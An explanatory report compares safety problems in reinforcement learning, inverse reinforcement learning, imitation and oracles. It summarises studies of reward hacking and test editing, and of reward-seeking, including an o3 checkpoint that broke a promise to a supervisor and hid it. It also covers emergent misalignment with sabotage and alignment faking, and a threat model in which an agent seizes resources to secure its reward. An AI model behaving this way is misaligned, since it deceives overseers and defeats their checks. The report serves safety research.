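# How safe are different ways of building AI? Reinforcement learning, inverse reinforcement learning, learning from demonstration and oracles

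## Four ways to build an AI system, and four questions to ask of each

This report covers four paradigms, or general ways of building an artificial intelligence (AI) system. They differ in what developers train the system on and what they mean it to output. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), it infers from people's behaviour what they want. In learning from demonstration, it copies a person. An oracle only answers questions.

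The choice of paradigm matters to AI safety, the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, because the paradigms go wrong in different ways. A robot that maximises a score and a robot that copies its owner can both damage a kitchen, but for different reasons that need different fixes.

Suppose we want a household robot to tidy a kitchen. Such robots exist. *MEM* (2026), a paper on giving robots a memory, includes the full instruction for a task called "Clean kitchen". The robot had to wipe the countertop with a sponge, dry it with a paper towel and throw the towels in the bin under the sink. It also had to put the mustard in the fridge, wash two plates and put the dishes in a particular cabinet. The instruction is long, but it doesn't tell the robot not to break the plates. A person would take that for granted, but every paradigm needs some way to convey it to the robot.

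### States, actions and rewards

Most of the vocabulary comes from RL. A state is the situation at one moment, including where the plates are, whether the counter is wet and how the robot's arm is bent. An action is what the robot does next, such as closing its gripper on a plate. The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. Each action changes the kitchen a little, the cameras take a new picture, and the robot uses the policy to choose again. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that the robot's own actions shape the data its sensors collect next. For example, if the robot pushes a glass behind the toaster, its cameras will no longer show the glass.

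A reward function gives a number to each situation or action and so says how good it is: perhaps 1 for a plate in the cabinet and minus 5 for a broken one. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less. Chance plays a part, since a wet plate may slip, so designers compare policies by their expected return, the average over all the ways things might go. In the notation of Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, slightly simplified, the value of a policy π is

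V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where s and a are the state and action at each step, R is the reward function, E means "the average of", and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Murphy gives an example with γ at 0.99. A reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps then counts as 0.86, and after 17 steps as 0.84, so a policy that dawdles scores slightly worse. With γ at 0 only the immediate reward counts, and a robot would have no reason to fetch a sponge, because fetching a sponge earns nothing by itself.

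The formula has no term for the kitchen's owner. Whatever the owner cares about has to enter through R.

### Four designs for one kitchen

An RL developer gives the robot a source of reward and the chance to practise, in a real kitchen or a simulated one. The output is a policy. The reward comes from a grader, which is the person, program or model that scores a system's outputs during training. For the kitchen robot, the grader could be a person who looks at the room at the end and presses one of two buttons. Because that signal comes late, the training method has to assign credit or blame among many earlier movements. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), a robotics company's account of a system that makes coffee and folds laundry, gives the example of a robot that grips the filter handle of an espresso machine at a bad angle and fails only later, when it tries to insert the handle. To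 deal with this, the company uses a second model that predicts how many steps remain until the task is complete, and an action counts as good if the forecast improves after it. Developers also train language models by RL, and the reward may then come from an automatic check of the answer or from a model of human judgements, as Murphy describes.

Learning from demonstration needs no reward function. The developer supplies recordings of someone tidying kitchens, and the output is again a policy. In the standard case, as *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it, the data are pairs of states and actions, and the learner has to approximate the policy of the expert that produced them. The expert may be a person steering the robot's arms by remote control, or another program. Behavioural cloning, the simplest version, predicts the demonstrator's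 action in each situation and takes it, but small mistakes can carry the robot into situations the demonstrator never met. Other methods use only the sequence of states, as in a video, and must guess the actions that led from one to the next. The paper also notes that developers generally don't intend the learner to outperform its expert, although some methods try to achieve this.

IRL can start from the same recordings, but it produces a reward function rather than a policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper on the subject, poses the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. "Optimal" is a behavioural model here, an assumption about how a person's goals produce their actions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the difference between IRL and copying as "why" versus "how". Suppose the owner always leaves the wine glasses upside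 down on a towel. A robot that copies the owner will put them there too. An IRL method might infer that the owner values dry glasses, and RL can then turn this reward function into a policy that would use a drying cabinet in a house that has one. But the method might instead infer that the owner likes to see glasses on towels. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis class IRL as a branch of imitation learning, since both begin with an expert's behaviour.

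An oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. The owner can ask it which pans can go in the dishwasher, or in what order to do the jobs, but any tidying is left to the owner. The definition doesn't specify what the developer gives the system in training. It could be, for example, an archive of questions with correct answers, or a grader's scores for answers the system has already produced.

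Working robots rarely come from a single paradigm. Physical Intelligence began with RL on data it already had, fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of each task, and then let the robot practise, with a human operator taking over when it went wrong and rewards marking how each attempt turned out. For espresso, practice on the robot more than doubled both the success rate and the number of successes per hour. *π0.7* (2026) describes the company's next general model, which learned partly from episodes that those RL-trained robots had generated, labelled for quality and speed, and matched their success rates. So some of the behaviour that a system learns by imitation can itself come from training on a reward function.

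### Techniques and artefacts

Three of the four names refer to techniques for building a system, and the fourth, oracle, refers to a kind of system. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) separates techniques, the methods and algorithms used to make a system, from artefacts, the kinds of system made. It sorts the field into fourteen categories of technique and ten of artefact. RL and IRL fall into the same category of technique, and learning from demonstration also fits the paper's definition of a technique. The paper classes an oracle as an estimator, an artefact that maps an input to an estimated output, along with medical diagnostic models and face recognition. A robotic cleaner is an agent, an artefact that perceives its surroundings and acts in them.

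Developers can therefore train an oracle with RL. The question is the state, the answer is the action and the grader's score is the reward, and training shapes a policy for choosing answers. They can also train an oracle by imitation, using answers that experts wrote. The kitchen robot is an agent whether its policy comes from practice, from copying or from an inferred reward function.

Some safety problems arise only when developers use a particular technique to build a particular kind of artefact. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the example of a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories. People will struggle to see how it reaches its results if it is a deep neural network, but much less if it is built from simple decision trees. By the same reasoning, the safety of an oracle depends partly on the technique used to build it, and the danger of RL depends partly on what it is used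 to build.

Research has not covered the combinations evenly. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues searched an archive of about 111,000 documents on AI, some 11,000 of them research papers, for keywords representing techniques, artefacts and safety issues. In the research papers, "specification and value alignment", roughly the problem of giving a system the right goals, was linked to only one technique, RL. Safety work on a given technique or artefact also tended to peak about five years after general research on it did. The pattern is rough, because it comes from keyword counts that end in 2018, and the researchers concede that the archive may miss venues that publish work on safe RL. Still, it suggests why a worry first worked out for RL agents needs re-examining before anyone applies it to an imitator or an oracle.

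### Four questions

A year earlier, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, had catalogued properties of AI systems that bear on safety, from the source of a system's goals to an operator's power to halt it. Four questions take in much of that catalogue, and they make sense for any pairing of technique and artefact:

1. Where does the objective come from?
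2. Can the system gain by changing the world or its own feedback?
3. What does it do in situations unlike its training?
4. Can people correct it?

In RL, the reward function specifies the objective, and someone has to write that function or replace it with a grader. IRL infers the objective from behaviour, using a behavioural model that someone chose. A cloned policy has no stated objective beyond matching the demonstrator, so it can take on the demonstrator's purposes without anyone examining them. Even an explicit objective is only one of three things that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish: the goal inside the system, the measure outsiders use to judge it, and what people ultimately want. In their example, a system's goal may be to get out of a maze quickly, while the judges of a competition count how often it steps on the same square twice.

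The training signal can also differ from the designers' goal because the goal takes too long to measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses a robot that cleans an office. Its designers would like to maximise the user's satisfaction after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so designers use something quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible.

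A measure that is easy to compute can lead to reward hacking, where the system gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Amodei and colleagues observe that if the office robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can disable its own vision. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans, it can make more messes. A designer might notice that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and reward the robot for the amount it uses, but the robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

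Hacking can also happen in much less dramatic cases. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) considers a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and gives an exact condition for this setting. A substitute reward can be hacked when the true reward ranks one set of rooms above another and the substitute ranks them the other way round. Suppose the rooms are truly worth 1, 2 and 3, and the designers simplify by giving one point for any room. This substitute can't be hacked because it reverses no rankings, although it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, while the true reward ranks them equally. If the bedroom is truly worth only 1.5, the same substitute can be hacked. The kitchen alone is then worth 3 and the other two rooms together 2.5, but the robot gets one point for the kitchen and two for the others, so it leaves the kitchen dirty.

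The question about feedback covers more than the reward function the designers wrote. A system may be able to alter the sensor, program or person that produces its score. It may also act on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when this goes against what users or developers want. This is called reward-seeking. Feedback can also arrive by routes that nobody planned. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe a behaviour that happens to gain a system more computing power, which improves its results and so reinforces the habit of acquiring resources. For an oracle, the question is whether its answers can change events in a way that raises its score.

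Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that learns strategies in an office that might be dangerous on a factory floor. They worry most about bad decisions that give no outward sign of being bad. A household robot faces distribution shift in each new customer's home. Physical Intelligence built an earlier model, π0.5, to clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

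It can be hard to tell whether a task is unlike those in the training data. The company asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot did part of the task after a few false starts, and did much better when a person talked it through the steps. Staff then searched the training data for anything that could have taught the model about air fryers. After a long search, they found two episodes in which a robot closed one, and some footage of a different robot in a public dataset.

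Hernández-Orallo and colleagues divide correction into two questions, whether an operator can halt a system while it runs and whether the operator can modify it or give it new goals. They also ask whether the system cooperates when the intervention conflicts with its goals. A robot rewarded only for finished kitchens loses reward each time its owner stops it halfway. At Physical Intelligence, an operator corrects a robot by taking over the controls, and the recording of the intervention becomes training data. The company says that this works well for obvious mistakes, but that for others it depends on the operator's ability to spot the right moment to step in and then do the job well.

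With an oracle, a person can intervene before anyone acts on its answer. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that systems that only give recommendations typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm, whereas systems that control the world directly can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct. But Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe a system that could cause harm through text alone, an automated philosopher that makes convincing arguments for suicide.

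## Reinforcement learning: when a system works for its grader

RL can make a system better at a task than anyone who could teach it, because the grader only has to recognise a good result, which is often much easier than producing one. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can tell who has won a game, so a program can play against itself millions of times, repeat what wins and keep improving after it surpasses the best human players. A program that only copied grandmasters would have little means of becoming better than them. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* lists software that beats people at chess and Go, and new designs for nuclear fusion reactors, among the successes of RL.

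The grader can check as little as the final answer. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used puzzles in which rules turn one string of symbols into another. They first trained a neural network on chains of simple rewriting steps, then trained it by RL with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was right. The network went on to solve problems that the researchers had kept out of its training. But when a grader doesn't check the method, the system may also use methods that its designers would have rejected.

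In 1933 the pathologist William Thompson posed the statistical problem behind RL. He asked how a doctor with two untested treatments should assign them to a series of patients to cure as many as possible. If the doctor always gives the treatment that has done better so far, they may miss a better one that just had bad luck early on, so they have to give some patients the other treatment to find out. An RL agent faces the same choice, and a good one will sometimes try an action just to learn how it affects reward. One argument that advanced RL agents would be dangerous depends on the agent running this kind of experiment.

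### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an idealised agent that has to work out its goal from what it observes in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. In an article for *The Conversation*, Cohen and Hutter explained the argument using a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent receives the number in the camera's picture as its reward. The box is always right, so the example doesn't depend on a badly written reward function.

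To collect as much reward as possible, the agent has to predict which actions bring reward. Every reward so far has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The agent's records therefore fit two hypotheses, that reward depends on the number on the box and that it depends on the number the camera sees. More records of the same kind can't show which is correct.

An experiment can show whether reward follows the box or the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent holds a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If reward follows the box, the next reward will be 0.6, and if it follows the camera, the next reward will be 1. The agent gets 1 because the designers wired the reward to the camera, and from then on it has no reason to care about the box.

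The agent may try this even if it thinks the camera hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose it gives the hypothesis a 1% chance, expects the box to stay at 0.6 for the next 1,000 steps, and would lose 0.1 of reward putting up the paper. If the hypothesis is right, the paper adds 0.4 of reward at every step, or 400 in all. At a 1% chance, the expected gain is 4, forty times what the agent would lose. An agent that looked only one step ahead would expect to gain 0.004, which is less than the 0.1 it would lose, so it would leave the camera alone.

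The household robot is in a similar position if its owner presses a button whenever the kitchen is clean. Its past rewards fit "clean kitchens bring reward" and "button presses bring reward" equally well, and it could tell which is true by getting somebody to press the button when the kitchen is dirty. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the signal itself was the goal, because all reward reaches the agent through the signal.

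A robot that holds up a piece of paper is useless but not yet a threat. It becomes dangerous when it tries to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 for ever. It can always use more energy to reduce the remaining risks a little further, such as an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person who wants to take the paper away. Cohen and Hutter infer that the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth to build a fortress around its camera, and that people would not survive.

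The argument needs several assumptions:

1. The agent plans ahead to get reward, and is capable enough to think of both hypotheses.
2. It has no strong built-in conviction that favours the box over the camera.
3. It is rational about experiments, and runs one when the likely gain exceeds the cost.
4. It can intervene in its own feedback, and can test the hypotheses without risking much reward.
5. An agent could in principle gain enough power to secure its feedback for good.
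6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat humans in a direct contest.

Each assumption is plausible for some agents and false for others. The fourth fails for a chess program, which can't reach the camera. The fifth and sixth concern systems much more powerful than the experiment with the paper requires. Someone could therefore accept that advanced agents will tamper with their feedback and still doubt that they'd take over the world's energy supply.

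Cohen and Hutter invite researchers to design agents that break the assumptions. The 2022 paper discusses five existing proposals and raises concerns about all of them. One is myopia, or planning only a short way ahead. It works as in the one-step calculation above but rules out most long tasks. Another is quantilisation, where the agent picks at random from the better actions that a trusted source might have taken, instead of searching for the best one. The others are risk aversion, imitation learning and IRL. A more radical option is to train a system so that the consequences of its outputs never feed back into what it learns.

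### Does training on reward produce an agent that wants reward?

The box-and-camera argument assumes an agent that already aims at reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this misdescribes what RL training produces. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If developers reward an agent for eating pizza, a reward optimiser would take the reward and skip the pizza, while an agent that had come to value pizza would eat it even without the reward.

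Turner's case rests on what reward does inside a common family of training methods, called policy gradients. In a simplified form, each action changes the network as follows:

θ ← θ + α R ∇log π(a | s)

θ stands for the network's internal settings, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The term ∇log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the settings to make that action more likely, and α is a small constant. R, the reward, only determines how far the settings move, so a large reward changes the network a lot and zero reward doesn't change it.

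The training program uses R in its calculations, but the network need not receive R as an input when it chooses what to do. A network can become very good at earning reward without representing reward. If a policy never covers the camera during training, training doesn't reinforce covering it, however much reward that would have brought. And a policy that has learned to aim for clean kitchens might recognise that it could cheat but have no goal that cheating would serve.

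In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and don't build a separate model of what actions lead to. The agent that Cohen and colleagues describe has such a model and plans with it, so the two sides are partly talking about different systems. Turner's point shows that "it wants reward" doesn't follow simply from "we trained it with reward". It doesn't rule out that some kinds of training could produce a network that thinks about its grader and acts on what it thinks. A language model learns from a great deal of human writing before any RL begins, and some of that writing explains how developers train and grade language models. Researchers can measure whether RL then teaches the model to use this knowledge.

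### Teaching two copies of a model opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made such a measurement in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They work at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A model that serves its developers and a model that serves its grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards exactly what the developers intended. So the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

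The team used synthetic documents to teach the model the grader's preference. A language model wrote thousands of memos, news articles, transcripts and other documents set in a world where an invented fact was true, and the researchers trained the model under study to predict this text. Afterwards the model tended to treat the fact as true. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models may take the statement for a test. When the team tried something like this on GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, it treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred.

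Most of the invented facts concerned harmless points of programming style. In Python, for instance, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an explicit loop. One copy of the model learned from documents in which OpenAI's automatic grader favored comprehensions and users favored loops, and another learned from documents with the preferences swapped. Each copy saw roughly 9,000 documents, half about the grader and half about the users. The documents described the preferences but never showed an AI model acting on them, so that the model couldn't imitate what it read.

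The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often they used comprehensions:

gap = (rate when the grader likes comprehensions and users like loops) − (rate when the grader likes loops and users like comprehensions)

A model that sides with the grader has a positive gap, and one that sides with users has a negative gap. The documents have to describe the two parties as wanting opposite things, because a model that reads about only one may assume the other agrees. This happened in an early version of the experiment, where the documents described one party at a time. A model that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and started writing comprehensions. A model might similarly conclude that users want whatever the grader rewards. It would then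 follow the grader to please the users, which would look like reward-seeking in the experiment.

To check the method, the team trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to its weak training. They also accept that differences between the sets of documents could skew any single measurement, so changes between two stages of the same model are better evidence than the size of one gap.

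They next applied the method to o3, a reasoning model from 2025. OpenAI had saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, at different points in an RL run meant to increase its capabilities. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't describe the version the public used. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more and more as RL went on. When the documents described conflicts between users and leadership, or between either of them and EU law, the gaps changed comparatively little. This suggests that the later models weren't just becoming more responsive to documents in general. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and mixed on others, and the researchers don't know why.

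The team also tested honesty, which is a less trivial matter than programming style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the job without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set swapped these two preferences. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

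| o3 checkpoint, without safety training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task. The belief that the grader rewards honesty made it honest, even though the leadership in that condition wanted the task finished. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a clear example, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the unit tests, small programs that check whether code works, would fail if it kept its word. It made the promise, called the tool anyway and didn't tell the supervisor. A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern, with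 a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late one.

The last part of the study tested models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used RL to train gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks, rewarding it for passing unit tests, and the model learned to edit the tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one when they chose between comprehensions and loops in short Python tasks. The same kind of training raised the gap in a second model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 points to 15. None of the documents mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest a more general habit of satisfying the grader, beyond the specific trick of editing tests.

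These results are evidence against the strongest reading of Turner's essay, that RL doesn't lead trained policies to care about what gets rewarded. At least one production run made a model much more responsive to its beliefs about the grader, sometimes at the expense of what it believed its developers wanted. But the results don't confirm the box-and-camera argument either, since no model in the study tried to take permanent control of its reward. An early checkpoint from the same run showed only a modest effect, so reward-seeking varies in degree and depends on training.

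The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. This result is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents and training recipe to work, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the recipe failed. Their own evidence that reward-seeking increases during RL comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks.

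Evidence from newer models comes from studying their internal activity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, including some where the model never mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's researchers located an internal representation of the grader. When they pushed the model's activity away from it, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This bears on Turner's claim that a policy need not represent reward, because this network did represent its grader and the representation helped it score higher.

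### When cheating spreads

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, found that learning to cheat at programming can change how a model behaves elsewhere. This is a bigger problem than the nuisance to programmers of a model that edits unit tests. They took a model trained only to predict text, gave it descriptions of ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in synthetic documents or in the prompt, and trained it by RL on tasks from Anthropic's real training environments.

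As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways that none of the tasks had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be better aligned than it was. When working as a programming agent, it tried to sabotage code, including the code for the study itself. After ordinary safety training with conversational prompts, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved as an agent.

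The study found three remedies that worked: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during RL that cheating is acceptable in this setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappears. A likely explanation is that what the model learns from cheating depends on how it understands the act. If it is rewarded for cheating when its instructions forbid it, it also learns to defy instructions, which doesn't happen when the instructions allow cheating. Højmark and colleagues call the remedy partial, because later work found that models trained this way can still generalise badly.

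The researchers deliberately taught their model how to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen by itself. It does make preventing cheating look more valuable, though prevention is difficult. A monitor can read the model's attempts and take away reward whenever it detects a cheat, but it then becomes part of the grader, and the model can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) test another method in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. They let the model learn from its cheating but direct that learning into a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this removed even some cheats that the monitor couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. They have tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

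Developers also can't rely on scores falling when a model learns a shortcut. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, describes language models that learned to look safe only in situations resembling a test, or to alter a score field they could reach. The paper reports that ordinary performance sometimes stayed level or improved while the shortcut became more common.

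Generalisation might also help developers. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used RL to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from health, science and education. They wanted to test whether the good behaviour would carry over to situations outside training. High scores alone couldn't settle this, because a reward-seeker that expects truthfulness to earn reward will also score well on a truthfulness test.

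### Running right instead of collecting the coin

An RL system can learn the wrong goal even when the reward function is correct and the system doesn't know that a grader exists. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard example, an agent that plays a simple video game. The developers rewarded the agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Running right and going for the coin produced the same behaviour and reward in training, so the difference shows only when someone moves the coin.

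Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent jumps over obstacles in the new level as well as ever, but it pursues the wrong goal. This differs from cheating, because the agent collected every coin in training by the intended means. It also differs from reward-seeking, because the agent doesn't act on any belief about what the grader will reward.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined where such goals come from. They trained agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and a small penalty for every other step. They then trained some agents again with a different object. Finally, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, many of them unlike anything it had seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

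Nothing in the training had determined how the agents should choose, so they might have wandered at random. In fact their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the choice between objects A and B as

P(A over B) = σ(score(A) − score(B))

where σ is a function that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Scores fitted to some pairs of objects predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. So the agents behaved as if they had preferences, and those preferences went well beyond the reward function.

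Shape usually mattered more than colour to the agents, so one trained on red crosses would tend to choose a blue cross over a red ring. Agents also kept goals from the first round of training after the second, even when the second round no longer rewarded them. If the objects in the two rounds shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about any new ones. Swapping the order of the rounds could change its final preferences a great deal. These are small agents in toy mazes, but developers also train large models in several stages, and the result is a reason to doubt that the final stage simply overwrites what the model learned earlier.

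### Variety cures one problem and may feed the other

The obvious remedy for the coin agent is to put the coin in different places during training. An agent that always runs right then loses reward, and training corrects it. More varied training is the usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation, and it works because pursuing the wrong goal eventually stops earning reward.

A reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader wants earns full reward in every new environment, so training never corrects it. More varied training tasks could even encourage reward-seeking. Suppose developers can run 10,000 practice attempts. If they spread them over 10 kinds of task, the model gets 1,000 attempts to learn the habits that suit each kind. If they spread them over 1,000 kinds, it gets only 10 attempts at each, which leaves little time to learn such habits. But it can still learn a strategy that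 works everywhere, such as "find out how they'll score this", from all 10,000 attempts.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, formalises this kind of reasoning mathematically. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The researchers checked it on several RL training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that carry over between environments, including reward-seeking.

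An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives a similar result. In it, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate by the end of RL, even if it was very improbable at the start. The boundary is close to a straight line when starting probability and variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that this requires learning to carry over between environments, so that a lesson about graders in one makes the AI think about graders in the next. The commenter adds that thinking about reward might also help an AI discover better strategies, and so improve faster than an AI with other motives.

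Like a reward-seeker, a model that tries to find out what its users want, and then does it, can use the same strategy on every task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. It suggests that techniques such as inoculation prompting could help well-meaning models score nearly as well as models with these motivations. A reward-seeker scores higher than a helpful model only on tasks where the grader makes mistakes about what people want, so the effect of adding more tasks depends partly on how well developers can grade them.

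## Inverse reinforcement learning: why behaviour does not reveal goals by itself

Much of the danger in RL comes from graders that reward the wrong thing. IRL offers a way around this because the developer doesn't have to write down what is good. Instead, an IRL method tries to work out the reward function by watching people. For example, it could watch people tidy a kitchen, which most can do even though few could list everything that matters in a tidy one.

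A developer with recordings of a person at work could also train a system to copy the actions, which is simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) write in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that researchers often prefer to learn a reward function when the system has to outperform people, work in new environments, or be interpretable. For example, if a kitchen's owner washes plates one at a time, a robot that has inferred she wants clean, unbroken plates can wash six at once and finish sooner. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a reward function as a succinct summary of preferences that stays useful when the learner's situation differs slightly from the demonstrator's.

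How accurate the inferred reward has to be depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between using IRL to imitate someone and using it to find out what they want. For imitation, a wrong reward function is good enough if it leads to the right behaviour. A system that makes decisions on someone's behalf needs that person's real goals, which are much harder to infer.

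### From perfect choices to noisy ones

When Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000, they assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally. A reward function then explains the behaviour if no other policy would have earned more. Too many reward functions pass this test for it to identify the demonstrator's goal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that even a reward function that is zero everywhere passes, since every policy then earns the same reward. To choose among the candidates, early methods picked the reward function under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by the largest margin.

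People also make mistakes, which perfect optimality doesn't allow for. Most later methods assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which any action is possible but better ones are more likely:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, meaning the expected return if the person takes a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The sum runs over every available action b, so the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how reliably the person chooses actions with higher values. Suppose washing a pan by hand has a value of 2 and putting it in the dishwasher has a value of 1. With β at 1, the owner washes it by hand 73% of the time. With β at 3, she does so 95% of the time, and with β at 0, she chooses at random.

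An IRL method runs this calculation backwards. If the owner washes 73 out of 100 pans by hand, the difference in value must be log(73/27)/β, which is about 1 if β is 1. So the method can learn how much better one action is than another, as well as which is best.

A close relative, maximum causal entropy, was the most popular form of IRL when *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) surveyed the methods. It assumes that people try to collect reward while keeping their behaviour as random as possible. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example where this assumption makes sense. A traveller can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. If they know they sometimes miss connections, they may take the direct train. The entropy term roughly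 captures this preference for plans that still work after a mistake.

Both models treat mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. If a person makes the same mistake every day, the method will treat it as a preference.

### One smoker, three explanations

Suppose a woman buys a packet of cigarettes every morning. An IRL method that assumes noisy rationality will infer that she values cigarettes highly, and a household robot that relies on that inference will keep her supplied. But she may be addicted and wish she could stop. To allow for this, the method has to infer both her goals and how they lead to her actions.

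Armstrong and Mindermann call this link a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and produces a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of a person's rationality, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R from it.

They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Unless we assume something about the planner, then, the woman's behaviour can't rule out a single reward function. Three of the possible explanations are especially simple:

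| Explanation | Reward for buying | Reward for not buying | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational and likes smoking | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| She is indifferent to everything | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed routine, whatever the rewards |
| She is anti-rational and dislikes smoking | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

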